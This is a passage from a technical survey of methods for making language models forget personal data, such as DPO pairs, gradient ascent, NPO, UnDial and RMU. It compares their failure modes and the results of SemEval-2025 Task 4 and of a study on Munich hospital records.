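After DPO, the model still answered most of the new questions about protected people. One plausible reason is that the rejected answers were particular sentences, which the model could make unlikely without changing its answers to other questions. The gradient would also have shrunk early in training at this β, and the study did not test a smaller value.

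Fine-tuning on "I don't know" worked much better for the protected people, but the model also began giving that answer about everyone else, since the reply doesn't identify the person it applies to. Refusals that named the person reduced this effect. Naming the person should also help in DPO pairs, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their subjects were well-known people, about whom the model had learned facts from many sources, so the results may not apply to a phone number that appeared on one page.

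Refusal pairs teach the model how to respond to a question, so they don't cover the case where a person supplies the opening of a contact page and lets the model continue. Masked-text pairs cover that case but not questions. Training meant to cover both needs both kinds of pair.

In a non-disclosing reply, the model helps with the request and leaves out only the identifier. Training on such replies makes the model more useful and less likely to refuse whenever a person's name comes up. But the pairs take more work because someone has to write a sensible reply for each situation, and a model trained on only a few situations may not generalise to new ones.

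### Both answers can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. A margin of 25 nats can mean that the preferred answer gained 5 and the rejected answer lost 20, or that they lost 10 and 35 respectively. If the preferred answer started out unlikely enough, it can gain all 25 while the answer with the phone number stays as likely as before. The loss is the same in each case, so a falling loss doesn't show that the phone number has become less likely or that the model has learned the intended reply.

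In practice, training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. The model represents each token as a vector, and in their explanation, training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for the two answers. That difference leaves out whatever "No" and "Never" have in common, including much of their negative meaning.

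The effect gets stronger as the two answers become more alike. Razin and colleagues measure the likeness from the internal vectors, called hidden embeddings, that the model computes before predicting each token. If $a$ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and $b$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = a \cdot b - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

Identical answers score 0, and answers with unrelated vectors score well below 0. Other work has similar findings for near-identical pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihood of both answers falls dramatically after DPO and links this to their similarity, giving an example in which the two differ by a few words. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that updates also affect answers with similar meanings, which could explain the fall.

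The risk that training lowers the probability of both answers is a particular concern for masked text, because the two answers are the same apart from the identifiers. The lost probability might shift to a harmless rewording or to another person's phone number, which a count of cross-memorisation would reveal. Razin and colleagues found that discarding the pairs with the highest scores prevented the damage in their refusal experiment, and worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred answers. For masked text, that could mean discarding most of the dataset, so the additional training may be more practical. At a minimum, the developer should log the log-probability of each answer separately during training.

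Training on refusal pairs can make a model refuse less often. In the same study, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The preferred and rejected answers were both refusals, and lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowered the probability of the preferred one. This should be less likely with a privacy dataset whose rejected answers always disclose personal data, but the audit after training should still include refusal rates on other unsafe requests.

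### What the loss does not ask for

The loss is computed from the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers to the training prompts. Any change to the weights that makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones will lower it, and no term measures whether the weights still link a person to an identifier. The model can therefore learn to withhold the identifier while keeping the link, in which case a different prompt or later fine-tuning may bring the identifier back.

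*Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises a family of methods, in which it includes DPO, for suppressing chosen token sequences instead of removing the underlying knowledge. The training also does not constrain where the lost probability goes, which the paper links to gibberish and invented answers.

The DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta M)$, keeps falling however large the margin $M$ becomes, so training can push an identifier's probability far below what it would be in a retrained model.

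### The privacy-mixing experiment

A small experiment from August 2026 shows this overshoot, although its purpose was to test what happens when a developer adds privacy pairs to an ordinary preference dataset. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, started with 500 pairs about helpfulness and 500 about harmlessness. They then added pairs built around 100 invented identifiers, in which the preferred reply withheld the identifier and the rejected reply disclosed it. Each identifier occurred 1, 5 or 10 times, for a total of 538 privacy pairs. One run used half of the privacy pairs, one used all of them and one used each pair twice.

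The team trained adapters for Gemma 3 270M and a compressed version of Gemma 2 2B for 100 steps with β set to 0.1. They repeated each run with five random seeds for the smaller model and three for the larger. To measure privacy, they gave the model the visible part of each identifier and averaged the log-probability it assigned to each token of the hidden part. To measure harmlessness, they counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the better of two replies.

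| Privacy pairs added | Log-probability per token, 270M | Log-probability per token, 2B | Harmlessness, 270M | Harmlessness, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | −7.95 | −7.35 | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| 269 | −9.49 | −11.76 | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| 538 | −9.71 | −12.62 | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| 1,076 | −10.64 | −31.91 | 42.7% | 48.9% |

Privacy pairs made the identifiers less likely in every average across runs. For the smaller model, the difference between no pairs and 269 pairs is only about twice its standard error, but the larger differences are clearer. Accuracy on the helpfulness pairs stayed within about two percentage points for each model. Harmlessness declined steadily in the smaller model but not in the larger one. Every harmlessness figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, so neither model is a good test of how much a treatment reduces safety.

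The baseline 2B model had never been trained on the 100 identifiers, so its score of −7.35, about 1 chance in 1,600 per token, is typical of strings it wasn't trained on. Because it had no memorised data to forget, the experiment shows that DPO can lower the probability of chosen strings, but not whether it can undo memorisation. Removing memorised data would mean returning its probability to this baseline. Training on 1,076 privacy pairs instead moved the 2B model far below the baseline, to an average of about 1 in 70 trillion per token.

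The test identifiers also came from the same 100 that supplied the privacy pairs, so the fall is little evidence of what happens with identifiers not used in the preference training. Yang, Liu and Li describe their measure as a diagnostic, not an extraction test. Every run had 100 steps, so training on more privacy pairs also meant training on fewer of the other pairs. The team suggests a follow-up that keeps the dataset size constant.

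A similar experiment could measure forgetting by first fine-tuning a model on the invented identifiers until it could complete them. The developer would then apply DPO and compare the result with a model given DPO without that fine-tuning.

### Personal data in the preference set

To make a phone number less likely with DPO, the developer has to include it in the rejected answers. This puts the data that the model is meant to lose back into a training set. Refusal pairs also link the number to the person more clearly than the original web page did, because the name is in the question and the number is in the rejected answer. If that person has asked for erasure, the developer now has another copy to protect and eventually delete, but may want to keep it to apply the same training to the next model.

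Preferred answers can be sensitive too. For example, a hospital letter with the names masked still describes a patient's illness. When no suitable reference model exists, Rafailov and colleagues advise training one on the preferred answers, which would teach it that text directly.

Existing protections for preference data may not suit privacy pairs. Jiang and colleagues developed a version of DPO with a formal privacy guarantee, but it protects only which of the two answers was preferred, on the assumption that their text isn't sensitive. In a privacy pair, the text is sensitive and anyone can guess which answer was preferred.

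Training can also reveal which pairs the developer used. Yang, Liu and Li tested this on the 2B model with a membership inference attack that scores each pair by its DPO margin, with each log-probability averaged over the answer's tokens. The attacker needs probabilities from both the treated model and the reference model. Random guessing would give a 0.5 chance of scoring a pair used in training higher than an unused one. The attack's chance was 0.80 for the baseline, after only 100 steps on ordinary preference data, and 0.60 to 0.63 for the runs with privacy pairs.

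In the run with 1,076 privacy pairs, the attack scored 0.81 on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness pairs, about the same as in the baseline. The overall figure fell because the attack scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on the privacy pairs themselves, so the fall doesn't show that they protect the rest of the dataset. Those scores may be low because the privacy pairs were so alike that training on some widened the margin for all of them. Some comparisons also had as few as 17 used pairs, so this result can't reassure a developer whose rejected answers contain real phone numbers.

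Using invented identifiers keeps real personal data out of the preference pairs. The developer then has to show that a model trained to withhold invented identifiers also withholds real ones it has memorised.

### Signs that the treatment has gone too far

A damaged model leaks less, so a drop in leakage means little until the developer has checked what else changed.

A common fault is excessive masking, in which the model replaces dates, drug names or places that the reader needs with placeholders. In the Munich study, learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or more caused this fault and a severe loss of earlier abilities. An auditor can detect excessive masking by counting placeholders in answers that call for no personal data. The baseline should be the model immediately before DPO, because fine-tuning on masked documents also teaches masking. In the hospital letters, that fine-tuning raised the number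 of placeholders from 1,788 to 4,507 before any privacy treatment.

Testing for excessive refusal requires questions that the model should answer, such as where a historical figure was born or what a hospital's published switchboard number is. The test set should also include people whose names resemble those in the forget set. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning on "I don't know" without any retain data left the model with 3% of its original accuracy on people it was not supposed to protect. Correct answers about the protected people fell by 96%, so a developer who tested only those people might have considered the training a success.

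Detecting a loss of general ability requires tests unrelated to privacy. DPO without retain data reduced the same model's average score on five general tasks from 62.5 to 37.4. The largest drop, from 71.9 to 26.9, was in predicting the last word of a passage. On two tasks with two answer choices each, the model scored within seven points of guessing. Retain data prevented most of this loss, whether the team trained on it in the ordinary way or penalised the model for departing from its original predictions on it.

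### What OpenAI says about its own training

OpenAI's *Consumer privacy* page (undated) states that the company trains its models to decline requests for private details about real people, such as addresses or contact information. According to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (undated), this applies even if the data exists online, and further training after pretraining is also meant to reduce the repetition of training data. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, contains a more general commitment to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI. When OpenAI announced an update to those rules, it gave violating personal privacy as an example of something a model should never provide detailed instructions for.

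These commitments amount to suppression, but OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* also lists measures that act earlier. The company excludes known sources that collect large amounts of personal data, filters what remains, and removes duplicates to make the model less likely to repeat its training text.

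## Unlearning by lowering the probability of chosen records

DPO requires a developer to supply a replacement answer for each identifier. Most unlearning methods need no replacement because they train the model to give the records in the forget set a lower probability. The simplest method, gradient ascent, ruins a model if it runs for too long, and most later methods are attempts to prevent that.

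### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training reduces the loss $-\log p$ on each record. Gradient ascent takes the same steps in the opposite direction, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average over the forget set, $y$ is a record and $x$ is the text before it. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied this to GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They chose 200-token passages known to be easy to extract and trained on 32 at a time, until the models did no better on them than on text they had never seen. The model with 2.7 billion parameters had predicted 93% of the tokens in these passages correctly, and afterwards it predicted 31%. Its average accuracy on nine general tasks barely moved, from 52.3%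 to 51.9%. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, fared worse: its score on dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6.

Jang and colleagues had to impose a stopping rule because the loss doesn't contain one. In ordinary training, the loss can't go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as a token's probability approaches one. Gradient ascent instead minimises $\log p$, which has no lower bound. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.01 when the token's probability is 0.99 and almost 1 once the token has become unlikely. The gradient is therefore largest on records that the model has already forgotten, and the resulting updates damage the model's handling of other text that depends on the same weights.

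Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They used *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which a model learns 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of the authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent brought it closest to a retrained model at the sixth step, and then it deteriorated sharply. The best step to stop at varied between tasks, and they found no pattern.

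A collapsed model repeats words or produces gibberish, but not every score reveals this. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on the smallest GPT-Neo at several strengths. At the strongest, the extraction score dropped to zero, which looks like perfect forgetting, but the repetition score for ordinary text rose from 0.04 to 0.99 out of 1. Developers often judge fluency by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. Perplexity improved from 17.2 to 3.4, presumably because endless repetition is easy to predict. Developers should therefore measure repetition or read some of the output.

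The damage also depends on how much the model has to forget at once. When Jang and colleagues made models forget 128 passages together, models of every size lost a good deal of ability. Forgetting the same passages in four successive batches of 32 did almost no harm. The kind of text mattered too. Forgetting eight passages of Enron email lowered a mid-sized model's average accuracy by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight passages from patents lowered it by 4.5. Jang and colleagues suggest that forgetting structured text does less damage, which is mildly encouraging for removing contact details.

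### Adding a retain set

The usual repair adds a second term, computed on the retain set $R$, that penalises damage to everything else. It comes in two forms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(R)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F) + \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, so minimising its negative is gradient ascent. The first form, gradient difference, trains on the retained data in the usual way. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's probabilities for every possible next token have moved from those of the original model.

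When the forget set consists of contact lines, a good retain set contains other people's contact lines, since unlearning is most likely to damage those. Ordinary training on them can strengthen the model's memory of those people's details. The KL term only keeps the model's predictions on those lines close to the original model's, but it requires an extra pass through the original model.

The forget term has no lower bound in either form, so the total loss can keep falling while the model deteriorates. In the TOFU experiment with 1% of the authors, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data also peaked at the sixth step and then declined.

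### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues changed the forget term itself. If the developer treats each record as a rejected answer and drops the preferred answer from the DPO loss, what is left is negative preference optimisation (NPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

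Unlike the DPO loss, the NPO loss falls only if the record becomes less likely. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight for each record:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

At the start of unlearning, the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1. With β at 0.1, $W$ is about 0.54 once the record's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats, 0.24 after 20 nats and 0.01 after 50. As β approaches zero, $W$ stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

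The loss now has a lower bound, but training still has no set stopping point. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes plain gradient descent. The Adam-type optimiser they used for their TOFU experiments may undo much of this slowdown if the gradients for all the records shrink together. A retain term should limit this effect, because its gradient does not shrink in the same way.

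The NPO experiments on TOFU compared the treated model's answers with those of a retrained model, using a statistical test in which a p-value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. A high p-value means the test found no difference, but it doesn't show that there is none. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set both passed and kept most of the model's ability. That version answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong facts. Such errors are fairly harmless in a biography, but a wrong phone number may belong to a real person.

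Later tests of NPO have been less favourable. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, Dong and colleagues found that NPO without a retain term hardly changed the model at first, then made it forget briefly before it collapsed. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) reports that on TOFU, when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO made it forget more aggressively than the alternatives did, but also made it notably worse at answering retained and unrelated questions.

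Part of the difficulty is that β has to suit the length of the record, because $W$ depends on the total fall in log-probability across all its tokens. A fall of 20 nats is large for a four-token phone number. Spread over a 200-token news passage, it is only 0.1 nats per token, so the passage remains almost as easy to extract as before, although three quarters of the push has gone. One value of β is therefore a poor match for a forget set that mixes single identifiers with whole letters.

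### UnDial

UnDial, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, gives the model a target to reach. The developer runs the original model over a record and, at each position, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the token that actually comes next. The softmax formula then turns the adjusted logits into probabilities:

$$q_t = \text{softmax}\left(z_t - \gamma\, e_{x_t}\right)$$

where $z_t$ holds the original logits at position $t$ and $e_{x_t}$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for every other. Training moves the model's predictions towards $q_t$, which stays fixed throughout. If the original model gave the true token a probability of 95%, a γ of 3 sets the target at about 49%, a γ of 5 at about 11% and a γ of 7 at about 2%.

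At each position in the record, the training target lowers the true token's logit by a set amount and leaves the other tokens in their original proportions to one another. This helps explain why UnDial can work without a retain set.

The three methods differ most in what they do once a token has become unlikely. In this example, the record is the last three digits of Marta Ilves's phone number, 318, treated as one token with a starting probability of 0.90. The table shows how strongly each method pushes down that token's logit. For UnDial, the push is the current probability minus the target.

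| Current probability of 318 | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | UnDial, γ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (original model) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 (retrained model) | 1.00 | 0.67 | about 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.001 |

When a record's probability has fallen to the level that a model retrained without the record would give it, gradient ascent is still pushing it down at full strength, and NPO still has two thirds of its initial weight. UnDial has stopped lowering the probability by that point, and gently pushes it back up if it drops too far.

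However, this example uses a γ of 9 because it suits this ending. With a γ of 7, the target would be 0.8%. If the original model spread its remaining probability evenly over the other 999 endings, 318 would still be eight times as likely as any other ending, and greedy decoding would still produce the real number. For a token the model had never memorised, with a probability of 0.001, a γ of 9 sets a target of about one in eight million. Using one value for a whole forget set will leave some records too likely and make others conspicuously unlikely. A developer could use the baseline audit to set γ separately for each token, but would need a good estimate of what a retrained model would predict.

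Because UnDial keeps the probabilities of the other tokens in proportion, it can also preserve the secret in another form. If the second most likely continuation after "Phone:" is the same number with a country code, UnDial makes that version more likely, unless the forget set contains it too.

On the smallest GPT-Neo, Dong and colleagues found NPO and UnDial about equally good at halving the extraction score. At stronger settings, NPO's score for text quality fell from 0.69 to 0.03, while UnDial's fell from 0.67 to 0.45. The untreated model scored 0.72, so strong settings of UnDial also reduce text quality. Raising UnDial's γ from 10 to 30 made almost no further difference, as the formula predicts, because a larger γ can hardly lower the target for the true token once it is near zero. Dong and colleagues also describe a version of UnDial that trains only on names and nouns.

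### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent, NPO and UnDial all work on the output probabilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model. Each layer turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. RMU picks one layer and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

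where $h_\theta$ is the hidden state at that layer, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, and $u$ is a random direction that the developer draws once and keeps. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the scrambled state and the weight of the retained data. On records to be forgotten, the layers above receive the same meaningless signal whatever the text, and on retained text they receive what they always did. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces. Both terms are squared distances that cannot fall below zero, so training has no reason to run away.

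RMU takes little compute. One experiment in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) reads the hidden state at layer 7 and trains only layers 5 to 7, so a training step can skip the layers above. The size of $c$ has to be chosen carefully. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes an adaptive variant that sets $c$ according to the size of the hidden states on the forget set.

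RMU comes from work on dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes the aim as making the model's internal states on hazardous topics more like those of a novice. RMU remains a standard comparison, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) measures a new method against both it and NPO. A topic such as virology is easy to separate from other text because it has its own vocabulary. But Marta Ilves's contact line looks like everyone else's apart from her name, and RMU has to scramble hers while leaving the others intact.

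### Refusal training without a rejected answer

A developer can also use ordinary fine-tuning to train the model to answer questions about protected people with refusals, while including retained data in the training. *TOFU* uses 100 wordings of "I do not know the answer" as the refusals, after finding the original DPO loss unstable and hard to optimise.

This training raises the probability of the refusal. Unlike DPO, it uses no rejected answer, reference model or β. The identifier becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all answers to the question must add up to one. The training does not directly lower the probability of the identifier's tokens, so the model may still produce the identifier when completing a contact page. The advantage is that the training set needs only the questions, so the developer never has to copy the phone number into it.

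The refusal loss reaches its minimum when the model always refuses, so training doesn't diverge as it does with gradient ascent. Its typical fault is that the model also refuses questions about people and subjects outside the forget set, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared it with DPO. Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. The wording of the refusals also needs checking, because those listed in the 2025 paper on noise injection include one stating that the subject wasn't in the model's training data, which would be false for a memorised record.

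### SemEval-2025 Task 4

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of these methods that includes personal data. It was part of SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned two open OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, until the models had memorised three collections: invented stories, 405 biographies of invented people, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Each invented biography gave a name, birthday, social security number, phone number, email address and home address. Teams had to make the models forget half of each collection and keep the other half. The organisers ran the teams' code under a time limit, on records the teams had not seen.

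The overall score was the average of three parts:

- The task score combined twelve results: completing a document and answering questions about it, for the forget and retain halves of each collection. It was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero.
- The membership score was $1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$, where AUC is the chance that an attacker using the model's loss ranks a forgotten text above an unseen one. It is 1 if the attacker can only guess. The organisers ran this test on Wikipedia biographies only.
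- The third part was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 7B model scored 0.494 before treatment, and the organisers disqualified entries that fell below 0.371.

The organisers received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The next table includes the organisers' results for the leading 7B entries. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for standard methods on the same private test, and *NLPART at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Sabzevari, Molazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes two DPO runs, the better of which is also in the table.

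| Entry | Overall | Task score | Membership score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA: gradient difference in chunks | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
| ZJUKLAB: two merged models | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
| YNU: random labels, then alternating ascent and descent | 0.470 | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus: adaptive RMU | 0.376 | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei: reciprocal of the loss | 0.326 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 |
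| NLPART: DPO | 0.165 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Baseline: gradient ascent | 0.394 | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 |
| Baseline: gradient ascent with KL term | 0.395 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 |
| Baseline: gradient difference | 0.243 | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 |
| Baseline: NPO | 0.188 | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 |

The winners, Premptis and colleagues, used the same loss as the gradient-difference baseline, which scored about a third as much, so how a developer runs a method can matter more than which loss it uses. They split the forget set into chunks of 32, an idea they took from Jang and colleagues, and followed every forgotten example with a fixed number of retained ones. They trained low-rank adapters, which limited how far the model could move. The result still depended heavily on the number of passes over each chunk. The attacker's AUC was 0.94 with four passes and 0.29 with seven, well below the 0.5 they were aiming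 for. When asked for one forgotten person's date of birth, the winning model produced alternating twos and fives without stopping.

Gradient ascent on its own scored higher overall than the fourth-placed team, although its MMLU accuracy was close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. A badly damaged model does well on the membership test because its loss no longer distinguishes texts it was trained on from other texts. The team SHA256 scored 0.711 overall on the 7B model, higher than the winner, but was disqualified because its MMLU accuracy was 0.275.

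ZJUKLAB merged a model that had unlearned too much with one that had unlearned too little. Its membership score of 0.048 is hard to interpret because the formula gives the same score for an AUC of 0.976 and one of 0.024. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that some of the information was still in the weights, but an AUC of 0.024 would mean that the unlearned texts had become conspicuously unlikely. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that membership and text-overlap scores are not enough to judge unlearning.

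The DPO entry achieved essentially nothing. Its 0.165 is a third of its MMLU accuracy, and an untreated model that recited every record would have scored the same. Sabzevari and colleagues used each record as the rejected answer. The preferred answer was either a replacement text by another language model, chosen to overlap with the record as little as possible, or a variant of "I do not know". One likely reason for the failure is their β of 0.5, at which only 5% of the initial push remains once the margin reaches about 7 nats. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same preferred answers also had a task score of zero. They also had only an hour of training on one processor. (The abstract published with Sabzevari and colleagues' paper names NPO instead of DPO, as does the organisers' summary, but the paper itself describes pairs and DPO.)

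NPO did better when Bronec and Helcl (2025) applied it more carefully in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, combining it with low-rank adapters and a KL term. Switching off the adapter recovers the reference model, so they didn't need a second copy in memory. A bug spoiled their 7B entry, but they came third on the 1B model with a score of 0.586.

The results on the invented biographies alone are the most relevant to personal data. The best score in every column of this table is 1, so a high score on the forget half means the model did not reproduce the data.

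| 7B entry | Forget: completion | Forget: questions | Retain: completion | Retain: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.799 |
| YNU | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus (RMU) | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.290 | 0.167 |
| iShumei-Chinchunmei | 0.634 | 0.567 | 0.392 | 0.470 |

RMU suppressed the forgotten people's details almost completely but, as expected, also suppressed most of the retained people's details. AILS-NTUA and YNU separated the two groups nearly perfectly.

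For email addresses, that separation is probably larger than retraining would produce. Every address in the dataset has the form firstname_lastname@me.com, so a model retrained on the other half would learn the pattern and very likely give the right address for a forgotten person too. The competition counted that as a failure, and the best entries answered almost none of the questions about forgotten people correctly. Someone who asked such a model for a list of people's email addresses could tell from the errors who had been deleted. The scoring also checked only one exact answer per question, and no membership test covered these biographies, so the near-perfect results show that the models suppress the data but not whether it was removed.

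### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Compute compared with ordinary fine-tuning | Main cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The records | About the same per step | Collapse unless stopped in time |
| Gradient difference | The records and similar retained data | More, for the retained examples and trial runs | Moderate if well tuned |
| NPO with a retain term | The records and similar retained data | Slightly more, for the reference probabilities | Moderate, and sensitive to β |
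| UnDial | The records | More, for the original predictions at every token | Gradual as γ rises |
| RMU | The records and retained data | Less, since it needs only the lower layers | High for people similar to those in the forget set |
| Refusal training | Questions, refusals and retained data | About the same per step | Refusals on other subjects |

A developer who has the records but no suitable retain set should try UnDial first, because it has a fixed target and doesn't depend on stopping at the right step. The evidence for it comes from fairly small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, so it is sensible to test a low γ before trying a stronger setting.

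Among these methods, gradient difference in small chunks has the best published result on personal data, but it requires a retain set of similar records and enough compute for repeated runs. It lowered the winning model's MMLU accuracy by about a tenth, which a hospital or bank may not accept. NPO with a retain term is a reasonable alternative if the records are of similar length. Gradient ascent alone is useful mainly as a baseline.

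Refusal training suits a hosted assistant whose users can only ask questions, and it's the only method here that a developer can apply without holding the identifier. It offers little protection once the weights are public. RMU makes more sense for removing a whole subject area the model doesn't need than for removing one person among thousands with near-identical records.

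## Comparing the methods on financial and hospital records

The organisers of SemEval-2025 Task 4 trained their models to recite invented biographies, so the competing methods had plenty of memorised text to suppress. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to draft follow-up plans isn't trying to teach it anyone's name, but the training letters are full of names. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, the Munich study, compares four treatments in that situation: DPO, UnDial, a variant that builds UnDial into the fine-tuning, and differential privacy. Szep and colleagues presented it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

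### The records and the tasks

The study uses one public collection of synthetic texts and two private collections from the orthopaedics department of the Technical University of Munich's hospital.

| Dataset | Size | What the model learns to do | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic financial texts in seven languages | 27,636 for training, 3,136 for testing | Sort documents into 52 types | Accuracy |
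| German pathology reports, 2020–2023 | 2,041 for training, 511 for validation and testing | Fill in five fields about a tumour | F1, which balances missed and wrong entries |
| German discharge letters, 1996–2014 | 26,306, of which 80% for training | Write the follow-up plan | BERTScore, which rates how close the plan is in meaning to the real one |

The researchers masked identifiers in the real follow-up plans to keep personal data out of the training answers. They concentrated on names, which occur 113,755 times in the discharge letters. These names belong to both doctors and patients, and the results don't separate the two.

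After fine-tuning, the model gave the names in the letters clearly higher probabilities than before, although no training answer contained them. Some of that rise may not be memorisation, because a model fine-tuned on thousands of German letters also learns where surnames go and what they look like. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also score identifiers from held-out documents and count only the difference between the two groups as memorisation. Szep and colleagues make no such comparison, and their control is the base model before any fine-tuning on the records.

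### How they trained each method

Most of the experiments use Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it with QLoRA, which trains low-rank adapters on top of a frozen model stored in compressed form. At rank 8, the adapters had 1.5 million trainable weights. Training stopped when the validation results stopped improving, and the team chose the settings for plain fine-tuning purely for task performance. These are the settings for the discharge letters:

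| Method | When it applies | Learning rate | Batch size | Privacy data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 128 | None |
| Differential privacy | In place of plain fine-tuning | 10⁻³ | 1,024 | None |
| Regularised variant | During fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 6,000 names |
| UnDial | After fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 6,000 names |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | After fine-tuning | 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 5,636 pairs |

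The bound that differential privacy puts on each record's influence depends on two numbers, ε and δ. If $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ is any set of models that training might produce, the guarantee is

$$P[\text{train}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[\text{train}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The team set δ to 10⁻⁵ and reported results for ε at 2 and 6. With ε at 2, one record can make an outcome at most about 7 times more likely, ignoring δ. With ε at 6, the factor is about 400, a much weaker guarantee. Training with this method was unstable. Larger batches and higher learning rates worked better than more passes through the data. Extra passes spread the same privacy budget over more steps, which made each step noisier.

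The researchers first ran UnDial with the recommended learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a strength γ of 3. They got better results with a rate ten to fifty times higher and γ between 5 and 7. Above a rate of 10⁻⁴ or a γ of 7, task performance dropped sharply and privacy didn't improve.

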